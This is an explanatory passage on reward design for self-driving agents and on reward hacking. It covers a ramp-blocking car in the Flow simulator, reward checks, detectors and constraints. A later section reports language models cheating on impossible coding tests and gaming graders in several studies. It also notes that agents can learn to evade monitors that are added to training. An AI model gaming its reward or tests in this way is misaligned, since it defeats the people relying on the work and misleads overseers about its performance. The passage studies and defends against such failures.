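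The bonus still leaves some incentive to stand still in nuPlan. The researchers dropped the 90-second rule there because runs last only 15 seconds. They also ignore collisions while the car is stationary, because it may be unable to avoid being hit by recorded traffic. A car that stops at once can therefore collect its 60 survival points with almost no risk. The trained agent drove anyway, scoring 94 out of 100 for route completion in recorded traffic and 91 in traffic that reacts to it. The bonus also deters crashing less as the run goes on, since a crash after one second forfeits 56 survival points and a crash with one second left forfeits only 4.

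## Choosing whose travel counts: the car that blocks a ramp

The rewards discussed so far score one car's drive. Designers who want to reduce congestion have to score everybody's travel, so they must decide which vehicles to count and how to combine many journeys into one number. Sometimes the easiest way to raise that number is to stop one car from travelling at all.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) showed this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* with cars joining a highway in the Flow traffic simulator. The cars on the highway follow a standard model of human driving, in which each car goes as fast as it can and slows down when it gets too close to the car ahead. A learned policy sets the acceleration of cars on the ramp, based on their positions and speeds and those of the cars directly in front of and behind them. The true objective is a short average commute, with some weight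 on gentle acceleration. The proxy reward replaces commute time with the average velocity of all the cars.

The researchers trained policies with neural networks of different sizes. Cars controlled by small networks merged, which slowed the highway slightly. Cars controlled by larger networks stopped on the ramp and stayed there, so the people on the ramp never arrived. Average velocity still rose, because the highway cars greatly outnumbered the ramp cars and no longer had to make room for them.

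Laidlaw and colleagues later reproduced the blockage and scored each policy by commute time, expressed as a negative number. A policy that imitated human driving scored −2,280, one trained on commute time itself scored −930, and one trained on average velocity scored −57,380, about 25 times worse than the human-like one. They had tuned the training settings to ensure that reward hacking would occur, so these figures show how bad the failure can get but are weak evidence of how often an ordinary project would run into it.

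### When blocking the ramp pays

Suppose ten cars are on the highway at 30 metres per second, and one car is waiting to join. If it merges, all eleven cars travel at 25 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the highway cars keep their speed and the average is 300/11, or about 27.3 metres per second. Stopping therefore earns more reward than merging.

Other cars may get stuck behind the car blocking the ramp, and each of them counts as a zero in the average. For merging, the table still uses an assumed average of 25.

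| Cars stuck on the ramp | Average velocity if they stay stuck | Better for the proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300/11 = 27.3 | Blocking |
| 2 | 300/12 = 25.0 | Neither |
| 3 | 300/13 = 23.1 | Merging |

With n cars on the highway and k stuck on the ramp, blocking gives a higher average than merging when 30n/(n + k) is more than 25, that is, when n is more than 5k. Whether the fault appears therefore depends on the traffic as well as the formula. A designer who tried this reward with four highway cars would see the ramp car merge properly, because blocking would give an average of only 24. With six highway cars, blocking would give 25.7, which is more than merging gives.

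Commute time ranks the choices differently. Slowing from 30 to 25 metres per second for a kilometre adds 6.7 seconds to each highway driver's trip, or 67 seconds for all ten. Holding the ramp car back therefore reduces total travel time as long as it waits less than about 67 extra seconds. A short wait for a gap is good driving on either measure, but beyond that limit, every second makes the total worse. Average velocity does not reflect how long a car has waited, because a car that has been standing for an hour lowers the average by as much as one that has just stopped.

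### Cars outside the count

As the queue on the ramp grows, blocking should eventually bring less reward than not blocking, but only if the simulation includes the queue. If the first car stops right at the start of the ramp, the cars behind it cannot enter the simulated road, and the average does not include them.

In *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (2021), Cui, Macke and colleagues had already found this weakness in a merging test from Flow. In their version, simulated human drivers came up the ramp, and the policy controlled about a tenth of the cars on the highway. About 2,200 cars an hour tried to enter the network. They trained one policy on average speed, one on Flow's original reward (which rewards every car for driving close to a desired speed and penalises small gaps), and one on outflow, the number of cars that leave the network.

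| Reward used in training | Average speed | Cars entering per hour | Cars leaving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human-model traffic) | 7.3 m/s | 1,725 | 1,558 |
| Average speed | 19.3 m/s | 1,408 | 1,379 |
| Flow's original reward | 19.0 m/s | 1,769 | 1,725 |
| Outflow | 16.2 m/s | 1,865 | 1,804 |

Under the policy trained on average speed, traffic moved more than two and a half times as fast as it did with human drivers, but 11 per cent fewer cars got through. Cui and colleagues explain that a controlled car can hold back the traffic behind it until the cars ahead have room to accelerate. On a circular road with a fixed set of cars, a controlled car can't keep any others out, so average speed is a reasonable measure.

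Outflow is harder to manipulate because a car that cannot enter will not leave either. It also gave better results on a larger road, a simulated stretch of Interstate 696 in Michigan more than ten times as long. The best policy trained on outflow let 1,017 cars an hour through, compared with 937 for human driving and at most 928 for policies trained on Flow's original reward.

Still, outflow counts every departure equally. If letting one ramp car in meant that two fewer highway cars got through, a policy trained on outflow would also keep the ramp closed. Cui and colleagues mention another possible objective, minimising the longest delay of any vehicle. This would protect the ramp drivers but might hold up a hundred people for the sake of one, so choosing between the two objectives is partly a question of fairness.

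### Cars that give up their own journey

Cui and colleagues got a more extreme result when they rewarded each automated car separately. Their first reward was the average speed of all traffic. One automated car stopped so that merging vehicles could drive at full speed, and outflow fell to 271 cars an hour, 17 per cent of the figure for human drivers. Each car also stopped receiving the reward when it left the network, so it collected more by staying.

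Outflow rose to about 1,750 with a more selfish reward, which penalized each car for every step it spent on the road and gave it no credit for other cars' speed. The best results, just under 1,800, came from combining a large share of this penalty with a small share of the collective reward and a 20-point bonus for leaving.

Klimke, Völz and Buchholz (2023) ran into a similar problem in *Automatic Intersection Management in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning*. Their planner controlled the automated cars at a junction that human drivers also used. To encourage cooperation, its reward counted the speed of both groups equally. The automated cars learned to stop far from the junction so that human-driven cars could pass without cross traffic. This disrupted traffic on the main road whenever a human driver appeared on the side road.

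They fixed this by penalising an automated car that moves at less than 1 metre per second with no car in front of it. The penalty is 0.01 points per metre from the stop point, and only the largest penalty counts. Stopping 50 metres away loses 0.5 points per step, but waiting at the stop point loses nothing, so a car can still give way. A car that creeps along at just over 1 metre per second avoids the penalty, as it would avoid most rules against standing still.

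Some designers include the ramp queue directly in the reward. The survey *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria* (2025) describes a reward that combines average speed in the merging area with a penalty for the queue on the ramp. In the example with ten highway cars, blocking raises the average by 2.3 metres per second, so if each metre per second earns 1 point, the penalty has to be more than 2.3 points per queued car. The gain from blocking grows with more highway cars but never reaches 5, so a penalty of 5 would be enough for any number of them. *Z-Merge* (2025) penalises queues both in the acceleration lane and on the main road before the merge. That seems wise, because penalising only one queue favours policies that move the delay to the other road.

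### Wrong weights, wrong quantity, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues divide faulty proxies into three groups. A proxy has the wrong weights if it gives one of the right considerations too much or too little importance. For instance, designers may care about commute time and emissions from hard acceleration, then set the penalty for acceleration too low. The ramp reward measures the wrong quantity because it uses velocity, rather than commute time, to capture congestion. A proxy has the wrong scope if it covers only part of the place or time that matters, as when a city monitors speeds on its highways and pushes the congestion onto local streets.

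A reward can have more than one of these faults. Average velocity in an open road network is the wrong quantity, and it also has the wrong scope if it leaves out cars waiting to enter.

The researchers tested nine proxies in four simulations. Besides traffic, the simulations covered pandemic restrictions, insulin treatment for diabetes, and *Riverraid*, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane.

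| Simulation | Proxy reward | Fault | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | Did not fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Fell suddenly |
| Traffic | Uses velocity instead of commute time | Quantity | Fell suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures velocity only near the merge | Scope | Fell suddenly |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | Weights | Did not fall |
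| Pandemic | Leaves out political cost | Quantity | Fell suddenly |
| Insulin | Uses cost instead of health risk | Quantity | Fell gradually |
| Atari | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | Did not fall |
| Atari | Adds a penalty for shooting | Quantity | Did not fall |

Larger networks lowered the true reward under five of the nine proxies, and in four of these the change was abrupt. The true reward fell under one of the four proxies with wrong weights and three of the four that measured the wrong quantity, but nine cases are too few to say which fault is more dangerous in general.

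The correlation between proxy and true reward was a poor predictor of reward hacking. Pan and colleagues found that the two rewards were mostly well correlated, yet many of the proxies still led to hacking. The ramp was the exception, with a negative correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation in the same setting, where higher speeds went with shorter commutes. The two findings are compatible because Laidlaw and colleagues measured the correlation under a baseline policy of human-like driving, and human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp permanently.

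### Do abler agents exploit rewards more?

Pan and colleagues conclude that more capable agents often exploit faulty rewards more. They measure capability mainly by network size. The evidence is convincing in the ramp case because the larger networks earned a higher proxy reward while the true reward fell. If they had learned badly, both rewards would have fallen.

They also varied capability in other ways. In traffic, they rounded the policy's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same, so it is debatable whether the agent had become any better at its task. In the Atari game, they trained an agent for longer on the proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight. Both rewards rose at first, then the true reward declined. Larger networks had not lowered the true reward under that proxy, so the effect of capability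 can depend on how it is measured.

It is unclear why a policy would need a large network to learn to block a ramp, since braking is so simple. One possible reason is that behaviours between merging normally and blocking the ramp score badly. A car that approaches slowly lowers the average speed, then forces the highway cars to brake harder when it merges. Merging normally would then be a local optimum, which larger networks may escape more easily. This could also explain why the change is sudden. A car either joins the highway or doesn't, so a slight shift in what the policy has learned can leave a car on the ramp indefinitely when it would otherwise have merged.

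The researchers picked these proxies because they were faulty, so five failures in nine don't tell us how often real reward functions fail. Three of the five also come from one simulator. But the velocity measure predates their work. *Flow* (2017), which introduced the simulator, judged its controllers by the velocity of the whole system and reported gains of at least 40 per cent over human driving. The ramp experiment has since become a standard test case. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) used it to evaluate a new training method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*.

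Most later evidence on capability comes from language models, and it is mixed. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave them programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and the strongest, GPT-5, cheated on 54 per cent of one set of tasks. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also found a threshold in a coding task, where visible hacking appeared only in models above a certain size.

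Other studies found the opposite. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had models write large programs and gave them tests for each feature. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all the models did very well on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden test scores was smaller for stronger models but never reached zero. This gap is an imperfect measure of hacking, because a model that doesn't hack will also have one if it is too weak to make the features work together. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less hacking as models grew from 2 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but even with the better of two reward designs, the largest model still had a hacking rate of 11.9 per cent.

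Whether good work can earn the top score may explain why these results differ. In *SpecBench*, a sound program passes every test, so a more skilled model has less need for shortcuts. In *ImpossibleBench*, no honest solution passes, and on the ramp, merging properly earns less than blocking, so in both cases skill only helps an agent find the exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) fits this explanation, since models cheated more when the task was harder and less when the shortcut was harder to find. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less hacking among the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models, but it could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder tasks.

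Ability cannot be the only influence on cheating, because newer Claude models cheated less on the impossible tasks than an older one did. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters on an imperfect imitation of a grader. The gap between the imitation's score and the real grader's was almost the same for both sizes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited a weak grader at comparable rates, although the larger ones gave better answers overall.

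For a driving project, the sudden changes may matter more than the average trend. Designers who test a reward on a small network and see cars merging could then train a larger one and find a car blocking the ramp, which is why Pan and colleagues also proposed ways to detect such policies. Some sudden changes can be predicted. *SimHack* (2026) forecasts when detectable hacking will begin in a planned training run, and its forecasts captured how the onset shifted with model size and learning rate. The method learns from reference runs, so it presumably works best for exploits already seen in those runs.

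## Testing a reward function before and after training

Designers can often tell before training that a reward function favours parking, circling or waiting at green lights. They do this by calculating the total reward that each kind of drive would earn.

### Scoring drives by hand

Anyone testing a reward function first needs to write down the whole problem: the reward formula, the termination conditions, the discount factor and the length of a time step. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one described all four thoroughly. For the other nine, they had to ask the researchers for the missing details.

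How heavily a discount factor reduces future rewards depends on the step length, which is easy to overlook. CARLA projects typically use steps of 0.1 seconds and a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward one minute away keeps 0.2 per cent of its value. The agent in *Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* has the same discount factor but steps of 2 seconds, so the same reward keeps 74 per cent.

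The designers then make up a handful of drives and calculate the return of each. Take an invented reward for a 1,000-metre route, with a traffic light halfway that is red for 40 seconds and green for 20. The desired speed is 10 metres per second, or 0 at a red light. Each second, the car earns 1 point minus a tenth of the difference between its speed and the desired speed. Arriving earns 20 points and a collision loses 60. Either one ends the drive, as does a limit of 200 seconds. Ignoring acceleration, a car that reaches the light with 20 seconds of red left could do any of the following:

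| Drive | Return without discounting | Return at a discount factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for green, then arrives | 140 | 76 |
| Does the same, but pulls out and holds up ten other cars | 140 | 76 |
| Stays parked at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes halfway | −10 | 3 |
| Circles a block until time runs out | 200 | 87 |
| Stays at the light until time runs out | 150 | 71 |

Circling scores higher than arriving, because the formula rewards speed in any direction and arrival ends further reward. Without discounting, staying at the light also scores higher than arriving. The drive that holds up ten cars scores the same as the considerate one, so the agent has no incentive to avoid holding up traffic. With discounting, a crash scores slightly higher than staying parked, because the penalty comes at the end and is discounted more than the points earned on the way.

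The first column shows how the reward function itself ranks the drives, and the second shows the ranking that a learning algorithm will train the agent towards if it discounts future rewards.

The designers should recalculate the table after every change. Raising the arrival reward to 100 points would give the good drive the highest total, 220 points. But later extending the time limit to 400 seconds would let the circling car earn 400.

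Software can run a similar test on recorded attempts. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares automated ways of writing reward functions for simulated robots, describes a method called CARD. CARD keeps recordings from earlier training and checks whether a new formula ranks the successful attempts above the failed ones. This check takes much less computation than training a new policy, but it can miss a loophole that no recorded attempt has used. Hand-made drives can include behaviour that no agent has tried.

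### The eight checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks. A reward function that fails any of the first four is faulty, and failing any of the last four is a warning sign.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Remedy | Result for published driving rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The formula rewards a way of driving, with no assurance that this is harmless | Separate the shaping from the true reward and report both, use a safe method, or remove it | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
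| Ranking of drives | A drive scores higher than one that people agree is better | Correct the ranking | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Accepted risk | The indifference point allows more crashes than people would accept | Match a standard based on human judgement | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager would have |
| Loopholes | A trained car repeatedly misbehaves and gains reward by it | Stop rewarding the behaviour | One mild case, no catastrophic ones |
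| Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about does not affect the reward | Add it | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Count it once | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the agent performs well | Adjust only the shaping, or the measurement of outcomes | All 8 teams who described their process |
| Incomplete description | A paper leaves out part of the problem | Publish and explain all of it | 9 of 10 papers |

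To check for shaping, designers ask whether each term in the formula measures a result of the drive or a way of achieving one. Knox and colleagues found clear shaping in 13 papers, arguable shaping in two and none in four. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Another penalised having the turn signal on. A reward for keeping right measures obedience to the law in US states that require it, but is shaping elsewhere.

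A penalty for fuel use reflects something people care about. If the weights are right, a car should still accelerate out of danger, because avoiding a crash is worth far more than the extra fuel. Points for staying in the middle of the lane are different, because a car can collect more of them while every outcome people care about gets worse.

Designers who use shaping should therefore report the true return separately. Of the eight papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, only three reported any return. Without the true return, readers can't easily tell whether a car crashes often because training failed to optimize the reward or because the reward was badly designed.

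When an attribute is missing from the reward function, the outcome it would have measured does not affect the return, as in the drive that held up ten cars. Similarly, if the reward covers progress but not passengers' comfort, the car may accelerate and brake violently. Designers can look for such gaps by comparing two drives that differ in only one outcome. If the returns are equal, the reward function does not measure that outcome. The reward in *Dynamic Input* has terms for speed and lane changes but none for collisions. This omission may be harmless if something other than the reward prevents collisions. Where designers cannot list every outcome, one proposal is to penalise the car's overall effect on its surroundings, but Knox and colleagues warn that this can have the same problems as shaping.

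Redundant attributes give an outcome too much weight. Knox and colleagues' example is a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs, which counts damage to the car itself twice. An invented choice between two unavoidable collisions shows how this can change the car's behaviour:

| | Damage to own car | Damage to others | Total damage | Penalty with own damage counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
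| Brake and hit a wall | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Swerve into another car | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Braking does less damage overall, but swerving has the smaller penalty. The collision and repair terms both count the car's own repairs, so the designers have to remove those repairs from the collision term and keep everything else. They can't delete either term, because only the collision term covers harm to other people and only the repair term covers wear from rough driving.

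### Recording outcomes separately from reward

After training, designers need a record of the car's behavior as well as the reward it received, because reward can rise whether the car is learning to drive well or to exploit a loophole in the reward function.

One developer's log, *Multi-Agent RL for Autonomous Driving in Waymax* (2025), describes 14 training runs and ten different failures. In three of them, the reward curves looked excellent, but the policy drove through parked cars in tests. In one of these cases, the agent's collision count had reached zero in training because the other traffic was always faster than its car, so it never had to react to a car ahead.

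Another of the three failures arose because the reward function penalised the car for every step in which it overlapped another vehicle but did not end the drive. Once the car was too close to stop, driving through the other vehicle faster reduced the number of penalised steps. At 9 metres per second and 9 metres from an obstacle, the policy assigned a probability of 94 per cent to accelerating. The developer replaced the repeated penalty with a single 200-point penalty that ended the drive. The final policy stopped 10.9 metres behind a parked car but still clipped a vehicle that cut in.

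A measure of behaviour can also mislead designers who look at it alone. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a model that generates the movements of simulated road users for testing self-driving software. The model learns from recorded traffic rather than by reinforcement learning, but users can steer it with reward scores. One score penalises speed, so it rises when road users slow down. Steering towards a higher score raised it by 51.3 in an early version of the model and by 8.15 in the final one, so the early version looks far more responsive on this measure alone.

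The researchers also measured the stall fraction, the share of road users that move less than 0.1 metres in a step. At ten steps a second, a road user counts as stalled if it is moving slower than 1 metre per second.

| When steered for speed | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the speed score | 51.3 | 8.15 |
| Stall fraction | 75.9% | 65.1% |
| Average speed relative to recorded traffic | 61% | 94.7% |

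The early version achieved its high score by making road users stop. The drop in average speed is a clearer sign of this problem than the stall fraction, which means little without a baseline. Even in the final version, the stall fraction was 65.1 per cent, presumably because much recorded traffic is parked or waiting, and steering for speed had raised it by only 2.1 percentage points.

For a driving agent, it would help to count only the time it spends stopped at a green light or on a clear road, and to compare that with a competent driver's time on the same routes. This would reveal even short waits at green lights.

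### Finding the cause of an unwanted stop

If the record shows a car standing where it should be driving, designers can use the loophole check to find out why. Knox and colleagues suggest estimating the return of the observed drive and that of the same drive with the smallest change that removes the bad behaviour. If the observed drive scores higher, the reward function probably has a loophole. By the same reasoning, if the corrected drive scores higher, the reward function ranks the two correctly and training is more likely to be the problem.

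In the invented example, the car that stays at the light earns 150 points and the one that drives on to its destination earns 140, so the reward is at fault. Under the Roach reward, by contrast, flawless driving scores higher than waiting at the line.

But the agent may lack the skill to perform the corrected drive. Designers can therefore also make the car pull away many times, let the agent's own policy drive on each time, and compare the scores with that of staying at the line. If staying scores higher, as it does under the Roach reward for an agent that crashes every few seconds, the agent needs a better starting policy or a reward that penalizes early attempts less. If driving scores higher, training has missed an improvement that the agent could already make, and more exploration may help.

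These comparisons should use the discount factor from training. In the invented example, staying at the light earns a higher return than arriving only if rewards are not discounted. If an agent trained with a discount factor of 0.99 still stayed there, it would have a training problem as well as a faulty reward.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

The loophole check starts from behaviour that somebody has already noticed. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* proposes detectors that could flag a bad policy automatically, without access to the true reward. They need a trusted policy, which people have judged acceptable but not necessarily excellent. The detector runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compares the two policies' action probabilities in the same situation. Large differences are grounds for suspecting the unknown policy.

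Pan and colleagues tried three versions of the detector. Two use the average difference over a run, measured by either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, both standard ways to compare probability distributions. The third uses the range of Hellinger distances over the run. The table gives the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

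| Faulty reward | Policies tested | Average, Jensen–Shannon | Average, Hellinger | Range, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, wrong scope | 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, velocity instead of commute time | 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

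Every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task. With the reward that led cars to block the ramp, the two averages did little better than guessing. The range did better there, but it was the weakest of the three on the other traffic tasks, so a designer who did not already know the fault could not tell which detector to trust. The samples are also very small.

These detectors measure how much a policy differs from a trusted one, not whether it does harm, so they could also flag a policy that drives better. If designers add a detector to the training objective, training rewards the agent for evading it, so Pan and colleagues say such detectors would have to withstand deliberate evasion. For a known danger such as a blocked ramp, recording how long each car waits is simpler and probably more reliable.

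### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers develop their reward function by training an agent, watching what it does, changing a weight or a term, and training again. All eight teams who described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

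A reward function can be overfit, meaning that it works well with one algorithm or setting and badly with others. Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

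Researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with a simple learning algorithm, varying the discount factor or the learning rate, and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, agreement between settings was only 0.04 to 0.12. With 107 functions and four algorithms, agreement ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

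In one case, agents trained with the DDQN algorithm went without hunger for 232,055 of a million training steps, while agents trained on the same reward with another algorithm, A2C, did so for only 107. The researchers had picked this case for its large gap, but when they repeated it 30 times, the averages still differed ninefold, at about 139,000 and 15,000 steps.

A grid with four reward values is far simpler than driving, but Jaeger and colleagues saw a similar reversal in CARLA when they enlarged the mini-batches. A team that had tuned its reward only with small mini-batches would have kept the Roach reward, which failed with large ones.

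Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could in the grid. Of these, 22 tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts. Fifteen of the 22 had overfitted, by the loose standard that they had discarded a reward that, with at least one of three algorithms, did much better than the one they submitted.

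More worryingly, the study also found that 53 per cent of participants submitted a reward that was wrong for the task in at least one layout, so even a perfect learner would have behaved badly there. Most participants had rated how good each situation was without considering how the points would add up. One gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stay at the water and drink for ever. A car that earns full reward for standing at a red light has a similar incentive to stay there.

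There is still a good case for tuning rewards, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* traces to Singh and colleagues (2009). They distinguished between the reward used to train an agent and the measure designers use to judge the result. On this view, the best training reward is the one that produces the best behaviour by the designers' measure, and it need not be the measure itself. Trying out rewards is a reasonable way to find it. Language models can now do much of this work by writing reward code and revising it based on training results, and their rewards typically perform much better than those written by people.

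But a reward tuned to raise a flawed measure can still produce bad behaviour. In the same paper's tests on simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling. Two of the researchers watched recordings and judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch, even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Likewise, a driving team that tunes its reward to raise the Driving Score could end up with an agent that crashes, because an agent can crash and still score well.

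Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of tuning. Designers may adjust shaping defined separately from the true reward, or correct the true reward when an agent's behaviour changes their understanding of what they want. Before settling on a reward, a team can also train with a different mini-batch size or algorithm and test on roads not used in the tuning. Gilbert and colleagues propose that teams keep a Reward Report and update it after the system goes into use. The report records what the system optimises, the assumptions behind it and the evidence that would challenge them.

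### Stops that engineers intended

A car may stop in the road even when its reward and training are sound. Engineers program robotaxis to stop when a sensor fails or the software cannot handle a situation, because stopping is usually safer than driving on. If one of these fallback stops blocks a street, the remedy is to change the fallback rule or make its trigger less sensitive.

A video of a stationary robotaxi doesn't show which part of the software ordered the stop or, if a learned policy did, which reward trained that policy. Investigators should find out both before they compare returns, because they can blame a reward function only if a learned policy made the decision.

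## Alternatives to a hand-weighted sum

Most of the rewards described so far are sums of several terms, with weights their designers chose by hand. With one badly chosen weight, a car can earn the most reward by parking or crashing. Some researchers therefore set limits on what the car may do, keep it close to human driving, learn the reward from people, or train with many weightings at once.

### Limits and rankings

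A designer who can't say how many points a crash should cost may still know how many crashes are acceptable. Constrained reinforcement learning uses that number directly:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{\text{progress}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{crash}}(\pi) \le d$$

Here π is the policy, J_progress is the average percentage of the route it completes, J_crash is its average number of crashes per trip, and d is the limit on J_crash. To require 2,000 kilometres per crash on a 1-kilometre route, the designer sets d to 1/2,000 instead of raising CaRL's crash penalty to about 200,000 points.

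A common way to solve this problem is to maximise

$$J_{\text{progress}}(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_{\text{crash}}(\pi) - d\big)$$

while adjusting λ during training. The algorithm raises λ when the car crashes more often than the limit allows and lowers it when the car crashes less often. In effect, λ is a crash penalty that the algorithm tunes by itself.

A parked car never crashes, so it satisfies the constraint for any d. It also stays within any limit on speed, hard braking or distance from the lane centre. Only the progress term rewards moving, so parking would solve a task made up entirely of safety limits.

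Even with the progress term, an agent early in training may mostly stay parked. Suppose it crashes halfway on one attempt in five, and the limit is one crash per 100 trips. Until it drives better, it can set off on at most one trip in 20 and must stay parked for the other 19. If the limit is one crash per 100 kilometres instead, it cannot set off at all, because driving any distance at its current crash rate would exceed the limit. Designers could also require a minimum average progress, but the agent can't yet meet both that requirement and the crash limit, so they would have to decide which to relax.

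A limit also gives the car no reason to be safer than required. If the limit is one crash in 2,000 trips and the car crashes once in 10,000, λ falls towards zero. The car can then crash up to five times as often for a little more progress.

Designers can also rank the rules, comparing drives by the most important rule and using the next one only to break ties. If collisions rank above comfort, no gain in comfort can make up for a collision. A weighted score doesn't guarantee this. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, point out that running a red light can raise a car's score in the nuPlan benchmark, which ignores red-light violations but penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress.

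If a ranking that puts collisions first is applied strictly, though, the car can never drive, because even a one-in-a-million risk of collision is worse than the zero risk of staying parked. Designers have to treat all risks below some threshold as equal and choose between those options by progress, which brings back the limit d.

A cruder way to enforce a limit is to end the drive when the car breaks it. *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025) does this for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights, though a car can obey all three limits by standing still. The best policy completed 97.4 per cent of a set of recorded traffic scenarios, but its training also used a weighted reward, so the figure does not show what the limits contributed.

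Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints and their weights. That is largely right, but designers can at least compare a crash rate with human driving records, which they can't do with a penalty of 200,000 points.

### Staying close to human driving

People rarely stop permanently on a ramp or circle a block until time runs out. A reward function that scores such behaviour wrongly therefore does little harm as long as the car drives roughly as people do. Laidlaw and colleagues base both their definition of reward hacking and their remedy for it on this idea.

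As noted earlier, they require a proxy reward R̃ to correlate with the true reward R under a base policy, such as a model of human driving. They calculate the correlation r over the situations and actions that occur under that policy:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right] > 0$$

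J(π, R) is the average reward R that a policy π earns, with later steps discounted, and σ is the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. Reward hacking means that a policy π trained on the proxy has a lower discounted average R than the base policy, or J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

Let Δ_true and Δ_proxy be the new policy's gains over the base policy in average true reward and average proxy reward, each divided by that reward's σ. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true gain:

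$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

χ² measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. If the gain in proxy reward exceeds the √χ² term, the true reward must have risen too. The researchers therefore train on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The proof requires that the new policy does only things the base policy sometimes does.

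An invented example shows the size of the penalty. Human drivers stand still for 1 per cent of their time on a ramp, and the correlation r is 0.8. If standing and moving are the only two situations, the penalty is as follows:

| Share of time the new policy stands on the ramp | √χ² | Proxy gain needed to outweigh the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.06 standard deviations |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.54 standard deviations |
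| 100% | 9.95 | 5.97 standard deviations |

The policy incurs almost no penalty for waiting briefly for a gap, but blocking the ramp has to raise the proxy enormously to outweigh the penalty. The protection is weaker where people often stand still. At a stop line where they stand half the time, a car that never moves has to raise the proxy by only 0.6 standard deviations. Including the colour of the light in the comparison helps, because people seldom stand for long at a green.

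In the traffic simulation where cars had learned to block the ramp, the penalty raised the true reward, again commute time as a negative number, from −57,380 to −1,150. The human-like base policy scored −2,280. Training with the penalty improved on the base policy by about 84 per cent as much as training on commute time itself. A simpler penalty, which compares only the choice of action in each situation, did nearly as well at −1,290.

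These are medians of five training runs at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A design team could not choose the strength this way without first writing down its true objective. The method can also be unreliable. One variant had a median of −1,340 but a standard deviation of 22,600 between runs, so at least one run must have performed very badly.

#### Adding imitation to a simple reward

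Designers can train the car to copy recorded human driving while it also learns from a reward, instead of penalising departures from a base policy. Lu and colleagues did this in 2023 with a reward that gave nothing for progress, so much of the incentive to make progress had to come from the human examples.

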